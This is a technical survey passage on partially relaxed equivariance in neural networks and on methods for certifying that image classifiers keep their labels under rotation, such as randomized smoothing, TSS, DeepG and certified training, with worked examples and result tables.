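Berndt and Stühmer treat the amount of symmetry as a setting to tune for each dataset. They compared several networks on three sets of three-dimensional medical images. The table gives the percentage of images each network classified correctly. The equivariant network covers all rotations in space, and the networks in the last two rows relax this symmetry.

| Network | Nodule | Synapse | Organ |
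|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.3 | 71.6 | 92.0 |
| Equivariant | 87.3 | 73.8 | 60.7 |
| Residual Pathway Priors | 80.1 | 69.5 | 93.6 |
| Penalty on the remainder | 86.2 | 77.4 | 93.3 |

The equivariant network did very badly on Organ, and Berndt and Stühmer suggest that it could not distinguish left from right. A weak penalty worked best on Organ and a stronger one on the other two datasets. On Synapse, the penalised network beat both the ordinary and the equivariant networks, although its results varied by about 2.5 points between training runs.

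In October, Jeong, Jang and Kim (2026) questioned whether the amount of relaxation needs such control in *Asymmetry Tunneling Beyond Adaptive Equivariance Relaxation*. They trained a strictly equivariant network with an unconstrained path that joins it once, after the last equivariant layer. Training signals cannot pass through the path into the equivariant network, and a multiplier weakens the path as the training loss falls. They then measured how much the path still contributed.

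In a simulation of charged particles, where the symmetry should hold, the path's contribution shrank to 0.8 percent of the equivariant features' size and did not improve the predictions. For recordings of people running, it remained at 35 percent and reduced the prediction error from 33.9 to 22.8, compared with 23.8 for an earlier method that adjusts the relaxation during training. For scanned objects, the path raised accuracy from 77.9 to 80.7 percent when the objects turned only about the vertical axis. When they turned in all directions, which removes most of the information about which way is up, the gain was only 1 point.

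These results suggest that a network can find useful asymmetry without careful control. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the path's extra capacity. None of their five benchmarks involves classifying pixel images. The small multiplier does not guarantee near-invariance, because the path learned larger outputs to compensate. Removing the path would leave an exactly equivariant network, but one trained to work with the path.

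Another group relaxes symmetry only during training. Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026), in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, published in November, add a positional encoding, a signal tied to a fixed frame that does not turn with the input. They reduce its strength λ to zero by the end of training, which restores the equivariant network. While λ is above zero, the equivariance error for any input is at most

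2λM^L‖p‖,

where ‖p‖ is the size of the signal, L is the number of layers and M limits how much each layer can magnify a difference. With M = 2 and ten layers, M^L is already 1,024, so the bound is useful mainly because it reaches zero when λ does.

Michaeli and colleagues tested this on ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional shapes stored as points.

| Network | Aligned shapes | Randomly rotated shapes |
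|---|---|---|
| Equivariant throughout | 83.7 | 83.6 |
| Symmetry broken in training and testing | 88.0 | 14.8 |
| Symmetry broken only in training | 84.6 | 84.6 |

The highest score on aligned shapes came from a network that relied on their usual orientation and failed when that orientation changed. The temporary signal improved accuracy by about 1 point and kept the invariance. It helped a weaker network much more, raising its accuracy from 67.5 to 79.6 percent, but barely helped a stronger one. On ImageNet, a temporary signal raised the accuracy of a nearly shift-invariant transformer from 70.6 to 71.1 percent, and accuracy also improved on shifted photographs.

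Temporary relaxation helps when a strictly equivariant network could perform well but is hard to train. It cannot help with MNIST6-180, because the finished network is invariant again and can score at most 50 percent.

### All or nothing

Also in November, Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *The Symmetry Budget*, studied a case simple enough to solve with formulas. Their network is a single linear layer that acts on d numbers arranged in a ring. The full group C_d shifts the numbers around the ring. A designer can demand equivariance to the full group or only to a subgroup C_k, where k divides d. This leaves d²/k weights to learn. With n training examples and noise of size σ, the expected squared error is roughly

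δ_k² + σ²d²/(kn).

The first term is the part of the true map that a C_k-equivariant layer cannot represent. The second is the error from learning the weights with limited data. More symmetry increases the first term and reduces the second.

Suppose the true map is fully symmetric except for a deviation of size ε in a random direction. On average, the first term is then

δ_k² = ε² · d/(d − 1) · (1 − 1/k).

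As a function of 1/k, each term is a straight line, and so is their sum. A straight line has its lowest point at one end, so the best choice is either full symmetry or none. The two are equally good at the critical sample size

n* = σ²d(d − 1)/ε².

With d = 12, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, n* is 825. The table gives the errors from the formulas.

| Training examples | Full symmetry, C12 | Partial symmetry, C4 | No symmetry |
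|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.046 | 0.051 | 0.072 |
| 825 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 1,500 | 0.042 | 0.039 | 0.024 |

Partial symmetry is never the best choice. Mohammad and colleagues compared six levels of symmetry at 60 combinations of ε and sample size, and an intermediate level never performed best. In simulations, the observed critical size was 926, close to the predicted 825.

The result changes if the deviation has a symmetry of its own. In one case, full symmetry misses 0.129 of the true map, but C4 misses only 0.0064. With 1,000 training examples, the formula gives an error of 0.132 for full symmetry, 0.015 for C4 and 0.036 for no symmetry. In the simulations, full symmetry was best up to about 50 examples, C4 from about 80 to 2,500, and no symmetry from about 5,000. Every choice keeps an exact guarantee after training, because C_k is a group.

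The formulas assume a linear layer and random, evenly spread inputs. Small nonlinear networks showed a similar switch from full symmetry to none, but Mohammad and colleagues say that estimating the deviation in a real dataset is an open problem. Berndt and Stühmer's medical results loosely fit both cases. On Organ, dropping the symmetry altogether gave almost all the gain, while on Synapse partial symmetry did best. The formulas describe average error for a task with one overall level of symmetry, so they don't cover a classifier that should ignore rotation for sevens but not for sixes.

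### Symmetry that nobody asked for

A network can also lose orientation information by accident if its design has more symmetry than intended. Consider a steerable feature of frequency m that describes a whole image, so that rotating the image by θ multiplies the feature by e^(imθ). A quarter turn leaves a plus sign unchanged, so multiplying its feature by e^(im·90°) must leave the feature unchanged too, which means the feature is zero unless m is a multiple of 4. If the network uses only frequencies up to 3, it therefore computes identical features for + and ×, which is a + turned by 45 degrees.

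Lin, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks*, work out this effect for symmetric shapes in three dimensions. In one example, k points are evenly spaced on a circle and another lies at its centre. Features with a single angular frequency below k lose the shape's orientation completely if the frequency is odd, and lose only its rotation about the axis if it is even. A higher frequency does not always help. With three points on the circle, features of frequency 6 are the same for the shape and a copy turned by 60 degrees. Choosing suitable frequencies prevents the loss for most equivariant maps.

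The loss in these examples comes from the input's symmetry. A 6 has no rotational symmetry, so the same argument does not show that a network must confuse it with a 9.

Hume, Bamberger and Bronstein (2026), in *Symmetry Slippage in Equivariant ML*, study unintended symmetry more generally. In their opening example, a network receives two arrows in the plane and should ignore rotations but respond to reflections. It uses only the arrows' lengths and their dot product, which depends on the size of the angle between them but not its direction. Reflections leave all three numbers unchanged, so the network cannot learn the task. Adding a number that changes sign under reflection fixes this. The network in this example cannot tell left-handed from right-handed arrangements, whereas telling a 6 from a 9 depends on orientation.

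The same thing can happen in an image classifier. If all its filters consist of plain rings, they are symmetric under reflections as well as rotations. If the network also pools over all positions at the end, it cannot tell b from d, even if the designer wanted invariance only to rotations. One can test for this extra symmetry by giving an untrained network a random noise image and its mirror image. If the scores agree for many random settings of the weights, the design itself is probably invariant to reflections.

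## Certifying rotations by random sampling

Randomized smoothing can sometimes certify that an image keeps its label over a limited range of rotations, even if the network has no built-in symmetry. It replaces the network's single answer with a majority vote over randomly altered copies of the image. The certificate depends only on the votes, so the method works for networks of any size and design.

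### Voting over random angles

Let f be any classifier. The smoothed classifier g rotates the image by many random angles β, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. The angles follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Fischer and colleagues proved that if rotations combine perfectly, g keeps its label under any rotation of up to

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

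in either direction. Here p_A is a lower bound on the probability that f gives a randomly rotated copy the winning label, and p_B is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Φ(z) is the probability that a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into z. If σ is in degrees, so is r.

For example, let σ be 30 degrees and suppose that 925 of 1,000 randomly rotated copies of a digit get the label 7. With 99 percent confidence, p_A is at least 0.90, so no other label can have a probability above 0.10. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.10) = −1.28, the radius is 15 × 2.56, or about 38 degrees. The program has to choose the label 7 beforehand from a separate batch of copies, because using the same copies to choose the label and estimate its probability would bias the result.

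The same formula holds for random noise added to the pixels, where r is a distance between images. *Position* (2025) gives this version, with confidence bounds instead of the exact probabilities.

### Where the proof needs rotations to compose

Suppose someone rotates the image x by an angle γ before g receives it. The smoothed classifier then votes on the copies R_β R_γ x. If rotations compose, these equal R_(β+γ) x, so the vote still uses rotations of the original image, but with angles centred on γ instead of 0.

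The two sets of angles overlap, which limits how far the vote can shift. In the worst case, all the angles at which f answers 7 lie on the side away from the shift. The probability of a 7 then falls from p_A to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |γ|/σ),

and the runner-up's probability rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + |γ|/σ). In the example, a rotation of 20 degrees leaves the 7 with at least 73 percent of the votes and the runner-up with at most 27. The two bounds meet at 50 percent when γ reaches the radius of 38 degrees.

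Replacing R_β R_γ x with R_(β+γ) x is the only step in the proof that uses a property of rotation, and it fails for pixel images because each rotation adds interpolation blur. To test the effect of ignoring this, Fischer and colleagues computed the radius for 30 CIFAR-10 photographs and tried 100 random rotations within it. For 14 of the photographs, at least one rotation changed the label, so the certificate was false. With a circular mask and retrained networks, 10 of the 30 certificates were false. When they replaced the two successive rotations with a single rotation by the total angle, none were false, which is good evidence that composition caused the failures.

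Even without a proof, the vote can be a useful defence. When Fischer and colleagues picked the most damaging of 100 random rotations within 30 degrees, an undefended CIFAR-10 network classified 26 percent of the rotated images correctly. Voting raised this to 85 percent on the same images.

### Absorbing the composition error

To repair the proof, Fischer and colleagues bound the composition error. For a given image, they look for a number E such that

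‖R_β R_γ x − R_(β+γ) x‖ ≤ E,

where the bars denote the length of the difference. They then replace f with a classifier h whose label cannot change when the image moves by a distance of up to E. Such an h gives R_β R_γ x and R_(β+γ) x the same label, so the proof goes through even though the two images differ.

The classifier h is also smoothed, but over pixel noise rather than rotations, so the method has two layers of voting. The outer layer rotates the image by random angles, and the inner layer makes many noisy copies of each rotated image. For MNIST digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, E is 0.45 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25. The radius, 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(p_A), must therefore be at least 0.45, which means one label must have a probability of at least 96.4 percent under the noise. With 200 angles and 10,000 noisy copies for each, certifying one digit takes two million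 runs of the network, or about 21 seconds.

No program can check every β, so Fischer and colleagues sample β and use interval arithmetic to bound the error over the whole range of γ for each sample. Interval arithmetic carries a lower and an upper limit for each pixel through the calculation. This gives a bound E that fails for at most a small share ρ of the random angles. To allow for these failures, they subtract ρ from p_A and add it to p_B. If all 200 rotated digits get the same label and ρ is 0.001, the radius is 57.2 degrees, the largest this number of votes can certify.

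The method is practical only if E is small. The bound needed to cover 99 percent of CIFAR-10 images was 0.55 with bilinear interpolation and 1.10 with bicubic interpolation, which uses more neighbouring pixels. The larger bound was too large for the inner layer to handle. This does not show that bicubic rotation is less accurate, because interval arithmetic tends to overestimate errors.

### The clean image and the image received

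With pixel noise, one can certify either the original image x or the noisy image x′ that the classifier receives, because the distance between them is the same in both directions. If that distance is 0.3, a certificate around x′ with a radius above 0.3 includes x and proves that the classifier gives both images the same label.

Interpolation breaks this symmetry. Rotating an image x to x′ and then back by the same angle gives only a blurred version of x, as with the lone bright pixel that ended at 0.38 of its original brightness. A certificate around x′ covers the images that further rotation of x′ can produce, so it generally does not cover x.

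Fischer and colleagues therefore distinguish two guarantees. For a distributional guarantee, one tries to prove for each clean test image that no rotation in the range changes its label. The share of successes predicts how often the same will be true of new images. An individual guarantee is a proof that an image the deployed system receives has the same label as its unknown original, provided that the rotation was within the range.

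For the individual guarantee, the program has to bound the composition error for every original that could have produced x′. To do this, it calculates limits on the value of each original pixel. Suppose a received pixel has the value 0.9 and one original pixel contributed to it with a weight of 0.6. The other original pixels can have contributed at most 0.4, so this one must have been at least (0.9 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.83. The angle is unknown, so the program allows for a range of weights. It combines the limits from all the received pixels and repeats the calculation with the narrower limits.

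On MNIST digits rotated adversarially by up to 10 degrees, this method classified 82 percent correctly and proved for 81 percent that the label matched the original digit's. It failed on large photographs because the limits on the original pixels were so loose that E was about 40, while the inner layer can handle at most about 2.

As a compromise, one can use a single E for every incoming image, chosen to cover about 99 percent of images. The certificate then also depends on the chance that the original image is among that 99 percent. This method certified 91 of 100 MNIST digits rotated adversarially by up to 30 degrees. The table compares its certified accuracy, in percent, with that of the distributional guarantee, which can use a separate and usually smaller E for each clean image. Both columns cover rotations of up to 30 degrees and come from the corrected version of the paper, which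 fixed a programming error.

| Dataset | Separate E for each clean image | One E for about 99% of images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 22 | 19 |
| ImageNet | 11 | 6 |

The ImageNet results come with a weaker guarantee. Bounding the error over all attack angles took too long for large photographs, so Fischer and colleagues tried only ten random angles. The resulting certificates hold against an attacker who picks rotations at random, but not against one who searches for the worst rotation.

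### Covering the range with sampled rotations

*TSS* (Li, Weber et al., 2021) avoids composition. Its classifier votes only over copies of the image with added pixel noise and never rotates the image. To certify a clean image for rotations of up to 30 degrees, the certification program rotates it by each of N evenly spaced angles in that range. At each angle α_i, the program checks that the label is correct and computes the noise radius from the votes. R is the smallest of these radii.

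This leaves the angles in between. Let M be a bound on how far any rotated image in the range can be from the nearest sampled one:

‖R_α x − R_(α_i) x‖ ≤ M, for every angle α and the nearest sample α_i.

If M is smaller than R, every rotated image lies inside a region that the noise certificate covers, so its label cannot change. The argument uses only single rotations of the same original image, so it holds even though rotations fail to compose.

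The sampled angles have to be very close together because R is small. With a noise level of 0.5 and a winning probability of 0.90, R is 0.64. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. A distance of 0.64 spread evenly over them changes each value by less than half a step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

To compute M, Li and colleagues place a finer set of angles between each pair of neighbouring samples and calculate the squared distance to the nearest sample at each of these angles. They also derive a limit L on how fast the squared distance can change per degree. If the squared distance is u at one fine angle and v at the next, d degrees away, it cannot exceed (u + v)/2 + Ld anywhere between them. L depends on the image. Pixels far from the centre contribute more to L because they move faster, and so do pixels in areas of high contrast.

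Using two levels saves most of the computation. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues give an example with 556 coarse angles and 200 fine ones in each gap, or about 110,000 angles. The fine angles require only image rotations, which take less than two seconds in total. The network classifies noisy copies only at the 556 coarse angles, with up to 10,000 copies at each. The program also stops sampling at an angle as soon as the radius is large enough, and stops processing the image at the first angle that fails.

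Like Fischer and colleagues' distributional guarantee, this certificate starts from the clean image, so it doesn't prove that a particular received photograph has the same label as its unknown original.

### What TSS achieved

Li and colleagues tested 500 images from each dataset, using certificates with a failure probability of 0.1 percent. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. "Under attack" means the label stayed correct against attacks that searched for a harmful angle or size.

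| Test | Undefended, clean | TSS, clean | TSS, certified | TSS, under attack | Undefended, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±50° | 98.6 | 99.4 | 97.4 | 98.2 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 88.6 | 83.2 | 70.6 | 76.4 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° | 88.6 | 82.6 | 63.6 | 69.4 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet, ±30° | 74.4 | 46.2 | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| MNIST, size ±30% | 98.6 | 99.4 | 97.2 | 99.2 | 89.2 |
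| CIFAR-10, size ±30% | 88.6 | 79.8 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet, size ±30% | 74.4 | 50.8 | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

TSS raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for rotations of up to 30 degrees to 63.6 percent, from the 22 percent reported by Fischer and colleagues. On ImageNet, it gave the first substantial certificates that hold against every rotation in the range.

On ImageNet, the protection lowered clean accuracy from 74.4 to 46.2 percent. Under rotation attacks, the protected network beat the undefended one by only 0.8 points, or four images out of 500. Under resizing attacks, the undefended network did much better, with 49.8 percent against 36.4. Li and colleagues explain that rotation or resizing alone is too weak to do much damage to an ImageNet network, while the protected network starts from a lower clean accuracy. When the attacker could also change the brightness by 20 percent,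 the undefended network fell to 21.2 percent under rotation, while the network protected by TSS stayed at 36.8.

A stronger attack might push the undefended network below 37.0 percent, but probably not by much, because these attacks started from up to 100 angles within a range of 60 degrees. For rotation alone, TSS certified 30.4 percent of ImageNet images but added little robustness.

The pixel noise causes much of the lost accuracy. When Li and colleagues halved the noise level for ImageNet rotations, clean accuracy rose to 55.6 percent, but certified accuracy fell to 9.8 percent because the radii became too small. Doubling the noise reduced clean accuracy to 32.2 percent and certified accuracy to 20.0 percent.

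Certification was also slow. Li and colleagues summarise the time as roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet image, but in their detailed results rotation averaged 2,358 seconds (39 minutes) and resizing 1,201. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image for 30-degree rotation took 141 seconds.

Resizing is hard for two-layer voting as well. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) reports that the composition error of resizing on CIFAR-10 was too large for a second layer of noise to handle with satisfactory accuracy, and that shrinking was harder than enlarging.

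### Later rotation certificates

Some later methods certify a higher percentage of images, but their guarantees are different. *DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) certified 91.8 percent of CIFAR-10 images and 39 percent of ImageNet images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and 96.8 percent of MNIST digits for up to 30 degrees. Like the first method in this section, its classifier votes over random angles. But its guarantee assumes that the attacker changes the angle before the software interpolates, so every vote uses a single rotation of the original, R_(γ+β) x, and there is no composition error.

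This fits a system that holds the original image and might rotate it by the wrong angle. A system that receives an already rotated file can only rotate it again, and the certificate does not cover the result. Alfarra and colleagues say their figures are not directly comparable with those of TSS or of Fischer and colleagues.

In *GSmooth*, Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022) extend smoothing to changes that have no simple formula, such as pixelation. They train a second network to imitate the change by encoding the image and the strength of the change separately, then adding the two codes. Adding random noise to both the strength and the internal code makes a certificate possible for the imitation. The certificate holds for the real change only if the imitation is accurate enough. Hao and colleagues derive a bound on the error and argue that its effect is negligible in practice.

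*COMMIT* (2024) applies smoothing to detectors for vehicles, including some that combine a camera with a laser scanner. It certifies a lower bound on the overlap between the predicted and true boxes under rotation. For all four detectors tested, the certified share fell to zero once the required overlap reached about 60 percent.

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) includes a test called "MNIST rotation certification", in which an equivariant network estimates the angle of a digit. The certificate limits how much pixel noise can change the estimate, but does not cover rotations of the input. Its radius was larger than an earlier method's on 94 of 100 digits.

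### Noise shaped by the data

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) proposes certifying robustness to the kinds of variation that occur in real data, without specifying a transformation in advance. Ordinary smoothing adds equal noise in every direction, although most directions in image space correspond to static that no camera would produce.

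For each image, the method finds the 500 most similar images in a reference set and uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which these neighbours vary most. It adds noise mainly in those directions. The noise in direction j has variance σ²λ_j, where λ_j is the neighbours' variance in that direction. Dividing each direction by √λ_j makes the noise equal in all directions, so the usual proof gives a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) in the rescaled space. In the original space, the certified region is an ellipsoid that extends σΦ⁻¹(p_A)√λ_j in direction j.

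Niazi and colleagues tested this on a network that predicts whether a face in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is smiling. At σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 92 percent, compared with 45 percent for noise that was equal in all directions. At σ = 0.02, the two methods performed about equally, at 92 and 93 percent. Comparing them at the same σ favours the new method if the neighbours vary little, because its noise is then weaker and its certified region smaller in most directions. With 100 votes and a failure probability of 0.001, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 1.5σ, so at σ = 0.5 the ellipsoid reaches at most three quarters of a standard deviation of the neighbours' variation.

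This is not a rotation certificate, because it specifies no range of angles and a rotated copy of the image generally lies outside the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid extends in at most 500 of the roughly 150,000 directions in which a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels can vary. To lie inside it, a rotated copy would have to differ from the original only along those directions, and by little enough in each. If all the neighbours are upright, nothing in the method makes this likely. Even if some are tilted, rotation moves an image along a curve that generally leaves the flat subspace containing the certified region.

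The proof also uses the original image's noise distribution for every changed version of that image. A deployed system would instead choose the noise using the changed image's own neighbours, so the certificate does not guarantee the label the system would return. Niazi and colleagues consider certificates for predefined transformations, such as TSS and those of Fischer and colleagues, easier to interpret than their own but limited to those transformations.

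## Certifying rotations by bounding every pixel

Formal verification can also certify an ordinary network over a range of angles, and its proofs have no failure probability. It needs no added noise or voting, so the deployed network runs only once per image.

The method follows each pixel as the angle changes. In the rotated image, a pixel's value p(θ) traces a curve, and the verifier encloses this curve between two straight lines:

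Aθ + B ≤ p(θ) ≤ A′θ + B′, for every angle θ in the interval.

Together, the lines for all the pixels describe a set of images that includes every rotated copy. The verifier then bounds the network's scores over this set. If the lower bound for the correct class is above the upper bound for every other class, no rotation in the interval can change the label.

Researchers call this linear relaxation. A simpler method gives each pixel only a lowest and a highest value, but this ignores how pixels change together. Suppose one pixel has the value 1 − t and another t, where t rises from 0 to 1 as the image turns. Their sum is always 1, but a verifier that uses only the range from 0 to 1 for each pixel must allow any sum from 0 to 2. Linear bounds give exactly 1 because they are written in terms of t, which cancels in the sum.

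### DeepG's three steps

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, a system that finds such lines. Its example follows one pixel of an MNIST digit as the digit rotates from 0 to 45 degrees (0 to 0.785 radians). Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

First, DeepG picks some random angles and computes the pixel's value at each. It then finds the line that lies on or below all these points and has the smallest average gap to them. For the five angles in the example, this line is 1.07 − 0.9θ.

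| Angle in radians | Pixel value | First line | Corrected line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The first line is below the curve at the sampled angles but not everywhere. At angle 0 its value is 1.07, which is above the curve because no pixel can be brighter than 1.

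The second step limits this error. Let e(θ) be the amount by which the line exceeds the curve. If e changes by at most L per radian, then on a piece of the interval with width h and midpoint m,

e(θ) ≤ e(m) + Lh/2.

L is a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast a function can change. DeepG derives it from the pixel's formula with interval arithmetic. The resulting limit on e is loose over the whole interval, so DeepG splits the interval into pieces and keeps splitting the piece with the highest limit. It stops when no piece's limit is more than a chosen tolerance above the largest error found so far. With a tolerance of 0.02, the largest error in the example lies between 0.08 and 0.10.

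The third step lowers the line by 0.10. The result, 0.97 − 0.9θ, lies on or below the curve at every angle from 0 to 45 degrees. DeepG finds the upper line in the same way but raises it instead of lowering it.

Because of this correction, the random samples affect how tight the lines are but not whether they are valid. A few samples are enough in practice. In a test with rotations of up to 2 degrees and resizing of up to 5 percent, Balunović and colleagues certified 96.5 percent of images with 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.01. Using 10,000 samples and a much smaller tolerance raised this to 98.2 percent, but computing the lines took 46 seconds instead of 1.2.

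### Why short intervals help

The lone bright pixel from the 45-degree example shows why one pair of lines can't cover a wide range. When the image turns by θ, the value at the pixel's original position is

p(θ) = cos θ (1 − |sin θ|).

This is 1 at angle 0 and falls to 0.43 at 30 degrees in either direction. A straight line that stays below the curve at both ends can't be higher than 0.43 in the middle, and the upper line must be at least 1 there. The enclosure therefore includes every value from 0.43 to 1 at angle 0.

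If the verifier splits the range at 0, each half of the curve is almost straight. Two parallel lines less than 0.01 apart then enclose the curve from 0 to 30 degrees.

Pixel curves have such kinks wherever the sampled position crosses into a new group of four pixels. Splits rarely fall on the kinks, but halving an interval's width still halves the gap near a kink. Where the curve is smooth, halving the width cuts the gap to about a quarter.

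The verifier checks each interval of angles separately and certifies the image only if every check succeeds. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) tested MNIST digits rotated by up to 30 degrees. Shortening the intervals from 6 degrees to 1 raised the share of images certified from 86 to 98 percent.

### From pixels to the label

A convolution computes weighted sums of pixels, and a weighted sum of lines is also a line. The verifier finds a lower line for the sum by using the lower lines of pixels with positive weights and the upper lines of pixels with negative weights.

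Nonlinear steps need their own enclosure. Suppose a value z lies between −1 and 3, and the network replaces negative values with zero. In this range, the line 0.75(z + 1) is never below the result, and the line 0 is never above it. At z = 0 the true result is 0, but the enclosure allows any value from 0 to 0.75.

Each such layer adds some slack, so the final limits can be too wide to prove that the label stays the same, even when it does. A failed proof therefore doesn't mean that some rotation changes the label.

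The same slack builds up if the verifier encloses every addition and multiplication in the rotation formula separately. DeepG avoids this by enclosing the complete operation at once. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, it certified 90 percent of images. Bounding each operation separately with lines certified 14 percent, and using simple intervals certified none.

### What DeepG certified

Balunović and colleagues picked 100 test images from each dataset and discarded those the network misclassified even before any transformation. The table gives percentages of the remaining images. "Attacked" means that at least one of 100 random transformations changed the label.

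| Test | Attacked | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 0.0 | 7.1 | 87.8 |
| MNIST, shifts up to 2 pixels | 1.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| FashionMNIST, size ±20% | 11.2 | 19.1 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 10.8 | 28.4 | 87.8 |

The two figures of 87.8 percent match only because they exclude images the network misclassified. Over all images, certified accuracy is 86 percent on MNIST and 65 percent on CIFAR-10, where the network classified only 74 of the 100 photographs correctly.

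The share of images DeepG could certify depended heavily on how the network was trained. For the shifted digits, it certified 12 percent with ordinary training and 46.5 percent after augmentation with shifted copies. Adding adversarial training, which uses deliberately harmful pixel noise, raised this to 77 percent. Adversarial training helps because the verifier's enclosure contains many images that are not shifted digits, and the network has to classify those correctly too.

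Larger networks were slow to verify. For a residual network with 312,000 neurons, Balunović and colleagues certified 91.1 percent of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 2 degrees, which took 528 seconds per image. Computing the pixel lines took only about 25 of those seconds.

### Super-DeepG

For the small networks, finding the lines was still a bottleneck. DeepG passes each pixel to a linear programming solver and then refines its error limit one split at a time, an approach poorly suited to graphics processors. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues published a faster version, Super-DeepG, in April 2026. It replaces both procedures with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once.

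The first formula uses the fact that the best lower line must touch at least one sample. If it touched none, raising it slightly would reduce the average gap. Super-DeepG therefore tries each sample as the touching point. In DeepG's example, the slopes from the first sample to the other four are −0.1, −0.2, −0.475 and −0.9. A line through the first sample stays at or below the others only if its slope is −0.9 or steeper, and −0.9 leaves the smallest gap. This gives 1.07 − 0.9θ, the line the solver found. Starting from the last sample gives the same line, and no valid line passes through any of the middle three.

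For the correction, Super-DeepG cuts the interval into N equal pieces and computes all their error limits in one pass. The slack that this adds is at most ε if

N ≥ L · width / (2ε).

On the MNIST images, L was at most 29 per radian, about half the full brightness range per degree. Splitting a 1-degree interval into 247 pieces is enough to keep the slack to about 0.001.

Cohen and colleagues tested the first 100 images of each test set. The table gives percentages of all 100 images and seconds per image.

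| Test | Clean accuracy | Certified | DeepG, seconds | Super-DeepG, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | 98 | 98 | 211 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 74 | 65 | 2,390 | 7.58 |
| TinyImageNet, ±5° | 59 | 18 | Too slow to run | 3.73 |

On MNIST, Super-DeepG certified every digit that the network classified correctly. Sampling only 10 angles cut the CIFAR-10 time to 1.90 seconds without changing the certified share.

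TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes, and the network had no special training for rotations. The method certified 18 of the first 100 test images. Even if those 100 are typical, the sample is so small that the share for the whole test set could plausibly be between about 11 and 27 percent. The intervals also had to be only 0.02 degrees long, which meant 500 separate checks for each image.

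*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) takes the opposite approach. It uses a few wide intervals and bounds the curve with several line segments on each side. At 6-degree intervals on MNIST, its method, PWL, certified 91 percent of images in 28.3 seconds each, while Super-DeepG certified 86 percent in 1.14 seconds each. Piecewise linear bounds are clearly tighter, but they require a slower solver, and Super-DeepG overtook PWL by using shorter intervals.

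### Training a network for certification

Instead of improving the verifier, one can train a network that is easier to verify. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, call their version certified geometric training. For each batch of training images, it picks a random angle θ and minimises

κ · loss(f(R_θ x)) + (1 − κ) · loss(f_worst).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the rotated image. The second uses f_worst, which combines the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible scores for all other classes over a short interval of angles around θ. The weight κ falls from 1 to 0.5 during training, so the network first learns to classify and then to keep its score limits tight.

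These bounds must be fast to compute because training uses them at every step. Yang and colleagues go back to simple intervals for each pixel. The interpolation weights depend on the angles but not on the image, so their verifier computes them once and reuses them for thousands of images. The pixel intervals are loose, and the verifier compensates by dividing the range of angles into very small pieces. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction, it uses 100,000 pieces of 0.0002 degrees each.

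On MNIST with rotations of up to 30 degrees, the trained network had a clean accuracy of 99.1 percent and a certified accuracy of 94.2 percent, measured on all 10,000 test images. Certification took less than a millisecond per image. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 80.5 percent and certified accuracy was 63.2 percent. DeepG's adversarially trained network had about the same certified accuracy but a clean accuracy of only 71.2 percent, so certified training was the better choice there.

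Yang and colleagues also ran DeepG on their own computer, where it took 78 seconds per image for this CIFAR-10 task. The 2,390 seconds in the Super-DeepG comparison come from a slower processor, so hardware probably accounts for much of the speed-up reported there.

The drawback of certified training shows on harder images. For TinyImageNet rotations of up to 5 degrees, the smaller of two networks had a clean accuracy of 26.0 percent and a certified accuracy of 13.1 percent, and the larger had 32.2 and 17.4 percent. Super-DeepG certified about as many images for a network that classified 59 percent correctly. The test sets differ in size, but losing about half the clean accuracy seems to have brought little gain in certified accuracy.

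Certified training also suits a network to a particular kind of proof. The simple interval method works well on networks trained for it, but on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network it never certified more than 23 percent of images, however short the intervals. Super-DeepG certified 65 percent on that network and matched the interval method on the network trained for intervals.

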